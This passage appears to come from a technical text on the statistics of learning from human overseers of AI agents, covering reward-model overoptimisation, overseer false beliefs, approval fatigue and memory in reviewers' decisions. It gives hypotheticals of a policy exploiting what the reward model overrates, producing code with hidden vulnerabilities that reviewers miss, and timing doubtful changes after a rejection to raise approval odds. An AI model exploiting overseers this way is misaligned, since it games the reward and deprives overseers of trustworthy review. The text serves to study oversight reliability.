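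This example also shows why a PAC bound on behaviour cannot be used directly in the formula. The fitted model predicts that the reviewer picks the safer change 51% of the time, which is correct, so no test of its predictions would reveal an error. But at the reviewer's true reward the assumed rule predicts 50%, and the KL term measures the difference between that prediction and the reviewer's actual behaviour. The engineers can't calculate this term without knowing the true reward. They need a reason from outside the log of decisions to believe that the assumed rule is nearly right.

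Hong and colleagues also assume that a learner with the correct rule would recover θ* exactly from the same data. This leaves out sampling error, so a PAC bound would need an extra term for it. They bound the error in the reward parameters rather than the loss in performance, because a new environment can magnify a small disagreement about rewards. If engineers know the environment and can show that the inferred reward is within η of the true reward at every step, the value of any policy over H steps is off by at most Hη. It is hard to meet that condition at every step with a reward function learned from examples.

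### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues first tested the relationship in three small grid worlds, where a simulated person could cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3 points or go to a nearer one worth 1. Some of these people underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. The next tests used the game Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from how a simulated pilot flew. The pilots misjudged the engines' power or had not finished learning the game. In every test, the error in the inferred reward was small when the assumed behaviour diverged only slightly from the actual behaviour.

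In the test with human data, ten people played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate their pooled flights. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner inferred the landing pad's position by modeling the pilot as a mixture of a near-optimal policy and the imitation policy. The error in the inferred position fell as the imitation policy's share rose.

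This is encouraging, but the mixture moves the assumed rule along a single path that ends at the correct one. A modeller without access to the human policy could make many other errors of the same size. The learner also had to infer only one number. Strong log-concavity can fail even in simple cases. Hong and colleagues give the example of a grid where moving up is best for low and high values of θ but not for values in between.

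The theoretical bounds for particular biases are much looser than the experiments suggest they need to be. In the grid world, which has five actions, a reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound allows a divergence of 750 when a person's beliefs about the next state are off by a total probability of 0.01. Noisily rational behaviour with those numbers could never produce a divergence much above 150, so the bound rules nothing out.

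### An overseer who misses things

The reviewer's choices may also be perfectly consistent with their goals but rest on false beliefs about what the agent did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to model those beliefs. They describe each run of the agent by features, such as how many syntax errors the code contains, and suppose that the overseer attaches a fixed weight R to each feature. If λ is the true strength of a feature and b is the strength that the overseer believes it to have, then

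true value = Σ λ·R, and grade = Σ b·R.

Lang and Forré call the second formula the observation return function because the overseer forms the beliefs b from observations. The engineers see the grades and want to know the true values.

One of their examples is about code. The table below shows the believed feature strengths from that example and the grades they produce if the reviewer's weights are −5 for a vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity.

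| Code block | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Block D contains a vulnerability that the reviewer overlooks, so its true value is −2 although its grade is 3. Suppose the engineers have grades only for blocks A to D. If they assume that the reviewer noticed everything, they will infer that vulnerabilities do not affect a block's value. If they model the reviewer's beliefs correctly, they will realise that the grades contain no information about vulnerabilities, because any weight on them fits, including one that rewards them. Narrower confidence intervals on the four grades would not help.

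Block E solves the problem because its vulnerability is obvious. The difference between the grades of E and D gives the missing weight of −5, which the engineers can use to correct their estimate for D. The reviewer doesn't have to notice the vulnerability in D, but the engineers have to know that the reviewer missed it.

Lang and Forré prove a general version. Some changes to the weights leave every grade the same, and the remaining ambiguity is exactly the effect of those changes on the true values. Modelling the overseer's beliefs removes this ambiguity if none of these changes affects any true value. It is enough that the true features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the feature strengths that the overseer believes in across the observations. For this to hold, the overseer must sometimes recognise every kind of flaw that can occur. Prior knowledge can also fill a gap, for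 example if the engineers know the ratio between two weights.

The theory assumes exact grades, and errors in them can grow during the calculation. If the engineers know each grade to within 0.2, they can use blocks D and E to calculate the weight of a vulnerability to within 0.4. But if the reviewer barely notices the flaw in E and believes its strength is only 0.1, the engineers must divide the difference in grades by 0.1, and they can conclude only that the weight is between −9 and −1.

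Engineers usually don't know an overseer's beliefs exactly, either. Lang and Forré show that a richer belief model can replace the correct one if it can represent every combination of true values and grades that the correct model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model and approximating the overseer's beliefs by prompting the model to consider the input as a typical human evaluator would. They report no experiments, and no one can confirm from grades alone that a belief model built this way meets the first condition.

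### When the new policy leaves the old data behind

Suppose the reviewer sees every fault and grades honestly. Engineers fit a reward model to the reviewer's grades of an old policy's work, then search for a policy with higher predicted grades. The search favours whatever the model overrates, and it can lead to kinds of work that were rare in the old data.

To limit this, developers commonly penalise departures from the old policy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting policy, which multiplies the old probability of each output by e^(r̂/T), where r̂ is the predicted reward, and rescales. A higher temperature T means a stronger penalty. Suppose all changes deserve the same grade, and the model predicts it correctly except for one kind of change, which makes up 0.1% of the old submissions and which it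 overrates by 1 point. The mean squared error on the old data is only 0.001. At T = 1, the new policy submits the overrated kind 0.27% of the time. At T = 0.1, it does so 96% of the time, and the predicted grade is too high by 0.96 points on average.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on this error:

|predicted value − true value| ≤ C · √L.

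L is the reward model's mean squared error on the old data. C² is the average, over the old data, of the squared ratio between an output's new and old probabilities. In the example with T = 0.1, C is about 30 and √L is about 0.03, so the bound is 0.96, which is exactly the actual error. If the new policy produces an output that never occurred in the old data, C is infinite and there is no bound.

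Tang and colleagues combine this term with a bound on sampling error that still holds when the policy is chosen after seeing the data. For rewards between 0 and 1, with 10,000 test prompts, one output per prompt and 95% confidence, the sampling error is at most 0.03 for a single policy chosen in advance and 0.05 for the best of 1,000 candidates, ignoring the penalty. More prompts reduce this error but don't change C·√L. Engineers also can't calculate L from their records, because L measures error against the true reward and the records contain only the reviewer's responses. A model that predicted the grades of blocks A to D perfectly would appear to have no error.

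An interval MDP handles rare cases more safely because each state-action pair has its own interval, which is wide if the pair has few visits. This works when the model has a manageable number of pairs. But nearly every program or paragraph that an agent writes is new, so a reward model has to generalise from similar examples, and it may be accurate on average while having a large error in a small region.

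Higuchi and colleagues prove a guarantee for a neural reward model under the strong assumptions that the inputs follow a normal distribution and that the reward depends on a single hidden direction in them. They bound the gap in true reward between the learned policy and a target policy. Lowering the temperature helps at first but also magnifies the learning error, so the guarantee is best within a limited range of temperatures. This range is narrower if an imperfect reward model also sets the weight of each training example.

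Experiments show the same turning point. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from a stronger "gold-standard" model. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when they generated several outputs and kept the one with the highest predicted reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports similar declines in many different simulated environments. It also derives a rule for stopping the optimisation early, with a bound on the regret, which is the reward lost relative to a comparison policy. A learned reward function that worked once may also fail when it is reused to train a new policy from scratch, as McKinney, Duan and colleagues document in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*.

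Engineers can lower C by collecting fresh grades on the new policy's work, which brings the training data closer to what the policy does. If the reviewer's rule is fixed, enough of these grades will correct the model's predictions for the changes it overrated. But they won't reveal faults that the reviewer cannot see. If the new policy writes code with more hidden vulnerabilities, the reviewer will give that code high grades too, and the updated model will predict those grades accurately.

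## What records of human decisions show

So far we have assumed that the reviewer follows a fixed rule and that errors come from what the engineers inferred. Whether real people follow a fixed rule has to be tested with data, and memory, drift and adaptation each require a different comparison. To detect memory, researchers compare a person's responses to similar cases that followed different earlier cases. To detect drift, they need comparable work by the same person at different dates. To detect adaptation, they need responses under at least two policies, preferably assigned at random.

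### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for memory in three groups of professionals who decide one case after another. They estimated

Y_t = β₀ + β₁·Y_{t−1} + controls,

where Y_t is 1 if the person approves case t and 0 otherwise. If only the merits of a case matter, and the previous case carries no information about them, β₁ is zero. A negative β₁ means that an approval makes the next approval less likely.

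Chen and colleagues first studied 357 US asylum judges, who made 150,357 decisions between 1985 and 2013. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random, and judges hear them in order of arrival, so a judge can't arrange for a weak case to follow a strong one. The mix of applicants changes over time, for example when a war starts, but this makes neighbouring cases more alike and would make a negative β₁ harder to detect. They also controlled for recent decisions by other judges in the same court.

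The loan officers took part in an earlier field experiment in India. In each session, an officer reviewed six real loan files in random order, and the experimenters knew which loans had later been repaid. The baseball umpires made about 1.5 million calls on pitches that the batter let pass. Pitchers don't throw at random, but cameras recorded where each pitch crossed the plate, so Chen and colleagues could compare calls on pitches in the same place.

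| Decision maker | Change in the chance of approval after an approval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Asylum judges, all | −0.5 |
| Asylum judges who grant 20–80% of similar cases | −1.1 |
| The same judges, with both cases on the same day and of the same type | −3.3 |
| Loan officers on flat pay | −8 |
| Loan officers on flat pay with moderate approval rates | −23 |
| Moderate loan officers paid for accuracy | −5 |
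| Umpires (a called strike counts as an approval) | −0.9 |

"Type" here means whether the applicant came forward voluntarily or applied after the government had begun proceedings. The often-quoted asylum figure of 3.3 points applies to a subset chosen because it was most likely to show the effect. Chen and colleagues estimate that the order of cases reversed 1.6% of decisions in that subset. Judges who grant or refuse nearly all applications show almost no effect.

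The pattern is stronger after a streak. A judge in the subset is 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after two grants in a row than after two denials. The gap is 3.7 points after a denial followed by a grant, and there is no significant gap after a grant followed by a denial. For umpires, two strikes in a row lower the chance of a third by 1.3 points, or by 2.1 if there was no swing between the pitches. The effect is larger among judges with less than the median eight years on the bench, and it shrinks as the same judge gains experience. Among umpires, it is ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone than for obvious ones.

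Chen and colleagues think the likeliest cause is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes is less likely than it really is. They tested several rivals:

- A judge with a private quota would care how many recent cases ended in a grant, but not which came last. Among judges and umpires, the latest decision still matters when the recent share of approvals is the same.
- People still learning where to set the bar might overcorrect, but umpires have an official strike zone.
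- An umpire making up for a bad call should reverse more often after a mistake. In fact reversals are more common after correct calls.
- Concern for appearances can't explain the loan officers, because nobody reported the order of their decisions to their banks.

They could not rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary case looks worse after a good one.

Most sessions in the loan experiment contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so the second loan, for example, had a 60% chance of being good if the first was good and an 80% chance if the first was bad. This explains little of the result. The officers approved 78% of good loans and 62% of bad ones. At those rates, officers who judged each file only on its merits would be about 0.6 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after an approval than after a rejection, but the observed difference was 8 points. The effect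 was also weakest where officers had the most to gain from spotting the pattern.

In all three settings, decisions violate the Markov assumption if the model's state includes only the current case. The records also show that engineers cannot guess whether a past decision makes an overseer more or less likely to repeat it. The imagined code reviewer becomes more alert after catching a fault and so is more likely to send back the next submission, whereas these professionals are less likely to repeat their previous decision.

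This kind of memory does little harm to an estimate of the overall approval rate, because alternating decisions average out slightly faster than independent ones. The estimate can mislead, however, when a new policy changes the order of cases. Suppose a reviewer approves half of all doubtful changes and shows an effect as large as that of the moderate loan officers on flat pay. The approval rate is then 38.5% after an approval and 61.5% after a rejection. Engineers who ignored the order of 1,000 past decisions would estimate the rate at between 45.7% and 54.3%. But an agent that learned to submit its most doubtful change right after a rejection would get it approved 61.5% of the time. Adding the previous decision to the state would fix this model but double the number of states.

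### Attention over a long session

Memory can also build up over dozens of decisions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has traditionally asked its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these prompts, but most of the commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue.

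Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Treating all 1,053 responses as draws from one fixed distribution would give a Clopper–Pearson interval of about 12% to 16% for the catch rate, which excludes both the early and late rates. An agent that often asks for approval would push its user into the range where the interval is most misleading.

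The decline is evidence of memory, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to swap the prompt. If the vendor did it after a set time, testers who clicked through quickly would make up more of the late group, and their carelessness would look like fatigue. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so the 13.6% may not apply to people guarding their own projects. Anthropic published the result in support of a product that replaces most human approvals with an automated check.

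Noticing a fault may restore a user's attention, as some users reported in interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*. In the controlled part of the same study, 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes introduced a hidden defect and sometimes failed visibly. They readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. A model of the overseer would therefore need to include the number of recent faults that the overseer noticed, because the number of recent faults in an audit is a poor summary of the past.

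### What a rising approval rate can mean

Evidence on drift should come from records that cover months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they have completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Interruptions also become more common, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.)

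The two trends together suggest that people are changing how they supervise. A user who approves every command has little need to interrupt, while one who lets the agent run must step in when something goes wrong. A model with a single "probability of intervening" would combine these two kinds of oversight, even though one is becoming more common and the other less. Neither trend measures how many faults people catch.

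The curve compares different people, so it can rise even if no user changes. Suppose cautious users always auto-approve 15% of their sessions and trusting users always auto-approve 45%. If one in six new users is trusting, the average among new users is 20%. If trusting users are more likely to continue and make up five in six of those who reach 750 sessions, the average there is 40%.

Such selection is plausible here. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day, and people who use a coding agent that heavily probably already differed from other users when they signed up.

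The agent also changed, since a user's 750th session often ran on a better model than the first. A person with a fixed rule such as "auto-approve when the agent is reliable enough" would then use automatic approval more. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions. It adds that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may be people gradually changing the setting to suit a preference they always had.

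Anthropic's internal records show that its staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have become less watchful, or the agent may have given them less to correct.

Whatever caused the rise, engineers can use this month's average to predict how often next month's users will auto-approve, as long as the mix of users, tasks and models stays the same. They need to know the cause when they extrapolate, because an individual's rate will stay the same if the rise comes entirely from selection but will keep changing if it comes from growing trust.

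To isolate drift, researchers would follow the same people over time, keep the agent unchanged and plant comparable test faults at intervals. Comparing people with themselves removes fixed differences between them, which is how Chen and colleagues separated a judge's growing experience from differences among judges. Keeping the faults comparable would remove the effect of harder tasks. Even then, a person might relax because the agent had performed well, which is memory rather than drift. Researchers would need a comparison group with a different agent to distinguish the two.

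Larger samples don't solve the problem by themselves. A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 sessions per person. So most people appear only once or twice, which is too few times to show whether an individual changes over time.

The record also has a break on August 14, 2026, when Anthropic began starting new sessions on several plans in auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action. Those who still approve commands by hand are increasingly people who chose to do so, or whose administrators chose for them. A trend fitted across that date would mix the effects of a product decision with changes in human behaviour.

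### Feedback that depends on the learner

Experiments can show more about adaptation than usage records can, because the researcher controls what the overseer sees. In an early study by MacGlashan and colleagues, participants watched a virtual dog walk to a goal three times and rated every step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The third walk was always the same mediocre route, which avoided forbidden cells but took a detour. The first two walks were bad, mediocre or good, depending on the group.

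People whose dog had behaved badly gave the first step of the third walk an average rating of +9.8. The average was −18.3 among those whose dog had been mediocre and −10.8 among those whose dog had been good. The first group's ratings differed significantly from those of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people rate an action by its advantage,

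A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s),

where Q is the expected total reward if the learner takes action a now and then follows its current policy π, and V is the expected total if it follows π from the start. If an action leads to a total of 5 points, its advantage is +3 for a learner that usually gets 2 and −3 for one that usually gets 8. This explains why the rating changes sign. It fits the rest of the data less well. A dog that repeats its usual mediocre route has an advantage of zero, but those dogs got the harshest ratings, significantly below zero. Some participants may have been punishing the dog for not improving.

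The experiment rules out feedback that depends only on the current state and action. It can't separate memory from adaptation, because the groups saw different histories. A trainer who compares each walk with the previous two would produce the same result without any idea of the dog's policy. The pattern may also be specific to the setting. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* notes that the type of feedback can vary between tasks and trainers, and that instructions can change it.

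One remedy that this 2019 survey suggests is to infer each trainer's type of feedback during training and adjust to it.

### How people respond to an AI system's error rate

Engineers who plan to replace an agent mainly want to know whether people will watch the new one as closely as the old. If researchers randomly assign people to agents with different error rates, the difference in how closely the groups watch measures the total effect of the error rate, whether it works through memory or in some other way.

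In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 US adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Whether the errors fell on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

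People reacted in the expected direction, but only slightly. If they had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and had cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Some may have bid low because they had to write the instructions themselves and doubted their own ability. The bids also measure willingness to rely on a tool, not the ability to spot its mistakes.

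Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, measured missed cases directly, though their subjects were looking for cancerous blood cells rather than an AI system's errors. On a commercial labelling platform, 290 people classified images of white blood cells. They received no feedback on two-thirds of the images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells. They saw the correct answer after classifying each of the rest, of which 20% showed cancerous cells for some groups and 50% for others.

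When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, people missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the images without feedback. When 50% did, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Both groups' no-feedback images were drawn from the same set in the same proportions, so the difference came from how people responded. But the groups saw different proportions of cancerous cells overall, 20% and 30%, so we can't tell from this design whether the feedback or the overall frequency caused the change.

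The effect is larger when the target is rarer. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students who knew that only 10% of images showed cancerous cells missed an average of 51.1% of those cancerous images. A majority vote of seven students did worse than one student, because a vote amplifies an error that most voters share.

If code reviewers respond in the same way, a catch rate measured on a careless agent's work will overestimate how often they catch a careful agent's faults. The same was true of the reviewer whose attention depended on recently caught faults.

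Reviewers' catch rates can fall even when their vigilance doesn't. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) examines people who check the matches made by face recognition algorithms. At the strictest setting, where an algorithm wrongly matches about one in 100,000 pairs of different people, reviewers detected false matches less than half as often as at looser settings. The false matches that survive a strict setting are harder to detect, so even a reviewer with constant vigilance would miss more of them. Detection also varied significantly between algorithms with similar error rates, so engineers can't assume that a catch rate measured on one system applies to another with the same error rate. They would have to include the difficulty of each error in the state.

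### A statistical test of the Markov property

Engineers who have only a log can still check whether the past helps to predict the next response. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed a test that makes two predictions at each time t. Let S_t be the state and X_t the state and action together. The forward prediction uses X_t to predict the next state, and the backward prediction uses X_t to guess the previous state and action. If the process is Markovian, the errors of the two predictions are uncorrelated:

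E[ {f(S_{t+1}) − E[f(S_{t+1}) | X_t]} · {g(X_{t−1}) − E[g(X_{t−1}) | X_t]} ] = 0.

The functions f and g are randomly chosen sines and cosines, which can detect dependence that a correlation between the raw values would miss. In their experiments, Shi and colleagues used 100 random pairs of these functions and compared events up to several steps apart. They rejected the Markov property if the largest correlation exceeded what chance would produce. Machine-learning methods supply the two predictions. The equation holds if either prediction is correct, so the error in the final result depends on the product of their errors, which is small when both are fairly accurate.

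Suppose the code reviewer catches 90% of faults when alert and 50% when lax, spends equal time in each mood, and stays in a mood for many faults. A model without moods predicts 70% every time. When the reviewer is alert, the catch rate is 20 points above the prediction for both the previous fault and the next one, and when the reviewer is lax, it is 20 points below for both. The product of the errors on consecutive faults therefore averages about 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 instead of zero, a difference that is easy to detect with 1,000 faults.

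A reviewer who was alert for the first half of the log and lax for the second would produce the same 0.04. The test rejects the Markov property under this kind of drift too, because its null hypothesis also assumes that the reviewer's rule never changes. A rejection therefore shows the engineers that their model is wrong, but not which of its assumptions failed.

### Estimating how many past steps matter

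Shi and colleagues also use the test to choose the length of the memory. They define the state as the latest k observations, with the actions between them, and raise k until the test no longer rejects. If it still rejects at the largest k they consider, they conclude that the process has a hidden state.

The procedure was applied to records from six people with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks. The state was each hour's average blood glucose, carbohydrate intake and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. For histories of one to four hours, the p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so with a threshold of 0.01 the procedure stopped at four hours. A dosing policy learned from four hours of history had the highest estimated value of the ten lengths tried, −52.57, compared with −90.82 for one learned from a single hour. These values were estimated from existing records, and no patient followed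 the policies. The example shows that leaving out history can lead to a worse policy, but it concerns the human body rather than how people judge a machine's work.

The procedure's threshold limits the chance of choosing too long a memory, but not the chance of choosing one that is too short. If four steps matter, the procedure has about a 1% chance of rejecting k = 4 and going on to a longer memory, which would only require more data. Stopping too early is worse, because the guarantee then rests on a false model. The chance of stopping too early depends on how strong the dependence is and how much data there is.

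In a simple regression of each decision on the previous one, the standard error of β₁ is about 1/√n. With 1,000 decisions, a test at the 5% level would miss a true effect of 3.3 points, like that of the asylum judges, about four times in five. Detecting that effect 80% of the time takes about 7,200 decisions, and detecting the umpires' 0.9-point effect as reliably takes about 97,000. A general test such as Shi and colleagues', which covers many kinds of dependence at once, will usually need more data than a regression aimed at the right kind.

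The test has even more difficulty with hidden states. Shi and colleagues simulated a standard problem in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and hears the correct side 70% of the time. The observations are not Markovian, no matter how many of them the state includes. At the 10% level, the test rejected the Markov property more than half the time in almost all settings, but it became less powerful as k, the number of observations in the state, grew. An overseer's trust is a hidden state of this kind, so the procedure could select a short memory length for an overseer when no finite length is enough.

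When the overseer has only a few possible responses, engineers can instead fit one model for each length of memory and compare them with the Bayesian information criterion, which combines a measure of fit with a penalty for each parameter. A model of yes-or-no decisions with k steps of memory has 2^k probabilities to estimate, so each extra step doubles the penalty. With unlimited data, this method selects the right length, but with limited data it tends to select too short a memory. For the 3.3-point effect, it would typically take more than 8,000 decisions for a model with one step of memory to score better than a model with none.

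Estimating an upper limit on the dependence is therefore more useful than reporting that the test found none. If 1,000 decisions give an estimated β₁ of zero, the 95% confidence interval still runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points. Engineers could widen their guarantee to allow for an effect of that size, but the interval covers only dependence on the previous decision.

Data from the old policy cannot show how the overseer will respond to a new one, no matter how much is collected. Two reviewers might both catch 90% of faults as long as at least one change in ten is faulty. If faults become rarer, one might still catch 90% while the other relaxes and catches 50%. When 20% of an agent's changes are faulty, the two reviewers' logs have the same distribution, so no statistical test of those logs can distinguish them. Shi and colleagues' test also assumes that a single fixed policy generated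 the data. To tell the reviewers apart, engineers would have to give them work in which fewer than one change in ten is faulty.

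## Guarantees for overseers with memory

If an overseer's rule is fixed but depends on the past, engineers can work out the source and size of a learned model's error and how much data they would need to remove it.

### An average over pasts

Suppose the reviewer, who catches 90% of faults when alert and 50% when lax, was alert for 80% of the faults in the log. A model that leaves attention out has a single catch rate to estimate, and the observed frequency approaches

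0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

The engineers pick 10,000 faults at random from a very long record, so that the draws are close to independent. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of 82% ± 1.4 points. They then launch a new policy that leaves the reviewer alert for only 20% of the faults, and the catch rate falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. Out of every 100 faults, the model predicts 18 misses, or about 19 at the upper end of its interval, but the reviewer misses 42. A sample of a million faults would make the interval ten times narrower but leave it centred on 82%.

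Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, prove a general version of this for Q-learning, a standard method of learning the value of actions from experience. Let z be the state that the learner records, s the true state including anything hidden, and μ the policy that collected the data. The learner ends up planning with the transition probabilities

P_μ(z′ | z, a) = Σ P(z′ | s, z, a) · ζ_μ(s | z),

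where the sum runs over s, and ζ_μ(s | z) is the long-run share of visits to z in which the true state was s. The first factor describes the overseer and the task, but the second depends on the policy. In an ordinary MDP the recorded state is the true state, so the second factor drops out and any policy that tries everything often enough leads to the same answer.

In the example, the error of 24 points is the gap between the reviewer's catch rates in the two moods (40 points) multiplied by the change in the share of faults seen by an alert reviewer (60 points). Engineers who knew both numbers could widen their interval to allow for this error. They can't work out either number from the overall count, because the same count could come from a reviewer who always catches 82% of faults or from one who catches everything in 82% of sessions and nothing in the rest.

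Averaging people's choices over different histories is harmless if software will carry out the averaged rule. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, propose that people steer a simulated agent around obstacles visible only at close range. The researchers record how often people choose each action for each view, ignoring what came before, and give the agent those frequencies as its strategy. A model checker can then calculate how often the agent will reach its goal safely. The result holds because the agent chooses at random with those frequencies, whereas a human overseer's choices would still depend on memory, even if engineers modelled them without it.

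Memory also affects which policies are worth considering. In an MDP with no time limit, there is always an optimal policy that is a fixed rule from states to actions. But in an example from Sinha and colleagues, where many positions look alike to the agent, the best fixed rule based on the current view earns a total reward of 4.02, while an agent that remembers its past actions can earn 10. A rule that repeats a cycle of three steps earns 7.48, and one with a cycle of nine steps earns 9.61. An engineer who wrongly assumes that the overseer is Markovian may therefore get a false guarantee and overlook better policies.

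### Recording more of the past

The most direct fix is to include the last k steps in the state. If the reviewer's response depends on nothing earlier, its probabilities are fixed for each combination of recent history and current action, so the original proof applies again. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (2022) formalizes this for problems with hidden states. If the last m steps always determine the hidden state, treating those m steps as the state makes the problem an MDP again.

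The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. The table shows how much data the engineers need if all that matters about each past change is whether it led to a caught fault. The goal is to estimate every catch rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are that accurate.

| Past changes in the state | Possible histories | Faults needed per history | Total faults |
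|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 738 | 738 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,431 | 46,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,125 | 2.2 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3,511 | 3.7 billion |

The totals assume, optimistically, that faults are spread evenly over the histories. If one change in 20 leads to a caught fault, a particular history with three such changes among the last five occurs about one time in 8,900. The engineers would need about 13 million faults to fill in that one entry. With less data, the interval for such a history may be so wide that the lower bound on a policy's value is vacuous.

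If the window is too short, the averaging problem returns. Suppose the engineers record only the last ten changes for the reviewer who is alert if any of the last 20 led to a caught fault. When none of the recorded ten led to a catch, whether the reviewer is alert depends on the ten before those. For this same recorded history, the catch rate is 81% under a careless policy, with faults in 20% of its changes, and 51% under a careful one, with faults in 0.5%.

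If the engineers know which part of this reviewer's history matters, they can replace the window with a single yes-or-no feature, whether the reviewer caught a fault in the last 20 changes. This reduces a million possible histories to two, so about 1,750 faults are enough data.

Chakraborty and Stone (2013), in *Cooperating with a Markovian Ad Hoc Teammate*, build a learner around such features. Two players repeatedly choose actions and share the payoff. The teammate's choice depends on features of their joint history, and the features' next values depend only on their current values and the players' latest actions. Some features depend on the whole history. For example, one teammate in the paper plays heads if the learner has played heads an even number of times so far. A single yes-or-no feature can record whether that count is even, which no fixed-length window of past actions can do.

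The learner begins with an ordered list of n candidate features. The first K of them include everything relevant, but the learner doesn't know K. It fits one model to the first k features for every k from 0 to n and compares each model with the next larger one. If an extra feature changes a predicted probability by more than sampling error can explain, the learner treats it as relevant. The thresholds come from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, as in the Markovian proof. Chakraborty and Stone show that, with high probability, the average payoff comes within 5ε of the best possible after a number of steps of order

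N_K · n³ · T³ / ε⁷,

times some logarithms. N_K is the number of combinations of values that the relevant features can take, and T is the number of steps that the learner plans ahead. N_K can be small even if the memory is long. But with N_K = 2, n = 20, T = 100 and ε = 0.1, the expression is already 1.6 × 10¹⁷. This is a worst-case bound and actual learning may be far quicker, but engineers could not use it to certify anything.

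The learner also has to see every relevant combination many times, which with a human reviewer means submitting many faults while the reviewer is lax. If the list lacks a relevant feature, the guarantee drops to the "security value", the payoff the learner can guarantee itself whatever the teammate does. In a game with a payoff of 1 when the players' choices match and 0 otherwise, the security value is 0.5, although full cooperation yields 1. For a coding agent, it would be the value of its work with a reviewer who catches nothing.

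### Modelling a hidden mood

Engineers can also treat the cause of the memory as a hidden state, as Zheng, Wu and Lin did for a driver. In the more general framework of Dave and colleagues, a person's choice depends on the AI platform's recommendation and the person's hidden internal state. The next internal state depends on the current one, the recommendation, the next observation and chance.

The platform keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible internal state given everything it has seen. Suppose it believes with probability 0.8 that the reviewer is alert, and then learns that the reviewer missed a fault. By Bayes' rule the new probability is

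0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.44.

If the mood persists, the predicted catch rate for the next fault falls from 82% to 68%. Dave and colleagues prove that the platform can keep separate beliefs about the person and the rest of the system without losing anything, and that together these beliefs can replace the whole history. A belief computed from the correct model, unlike an average over the log, does not depend on which policy collected the data.

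The belief update they derive omits the person's action, so in this example it would leave the probability of alertness at 0.8 after the miss. This is simple to correct because the platform observes the action, and their numerical example does use it.

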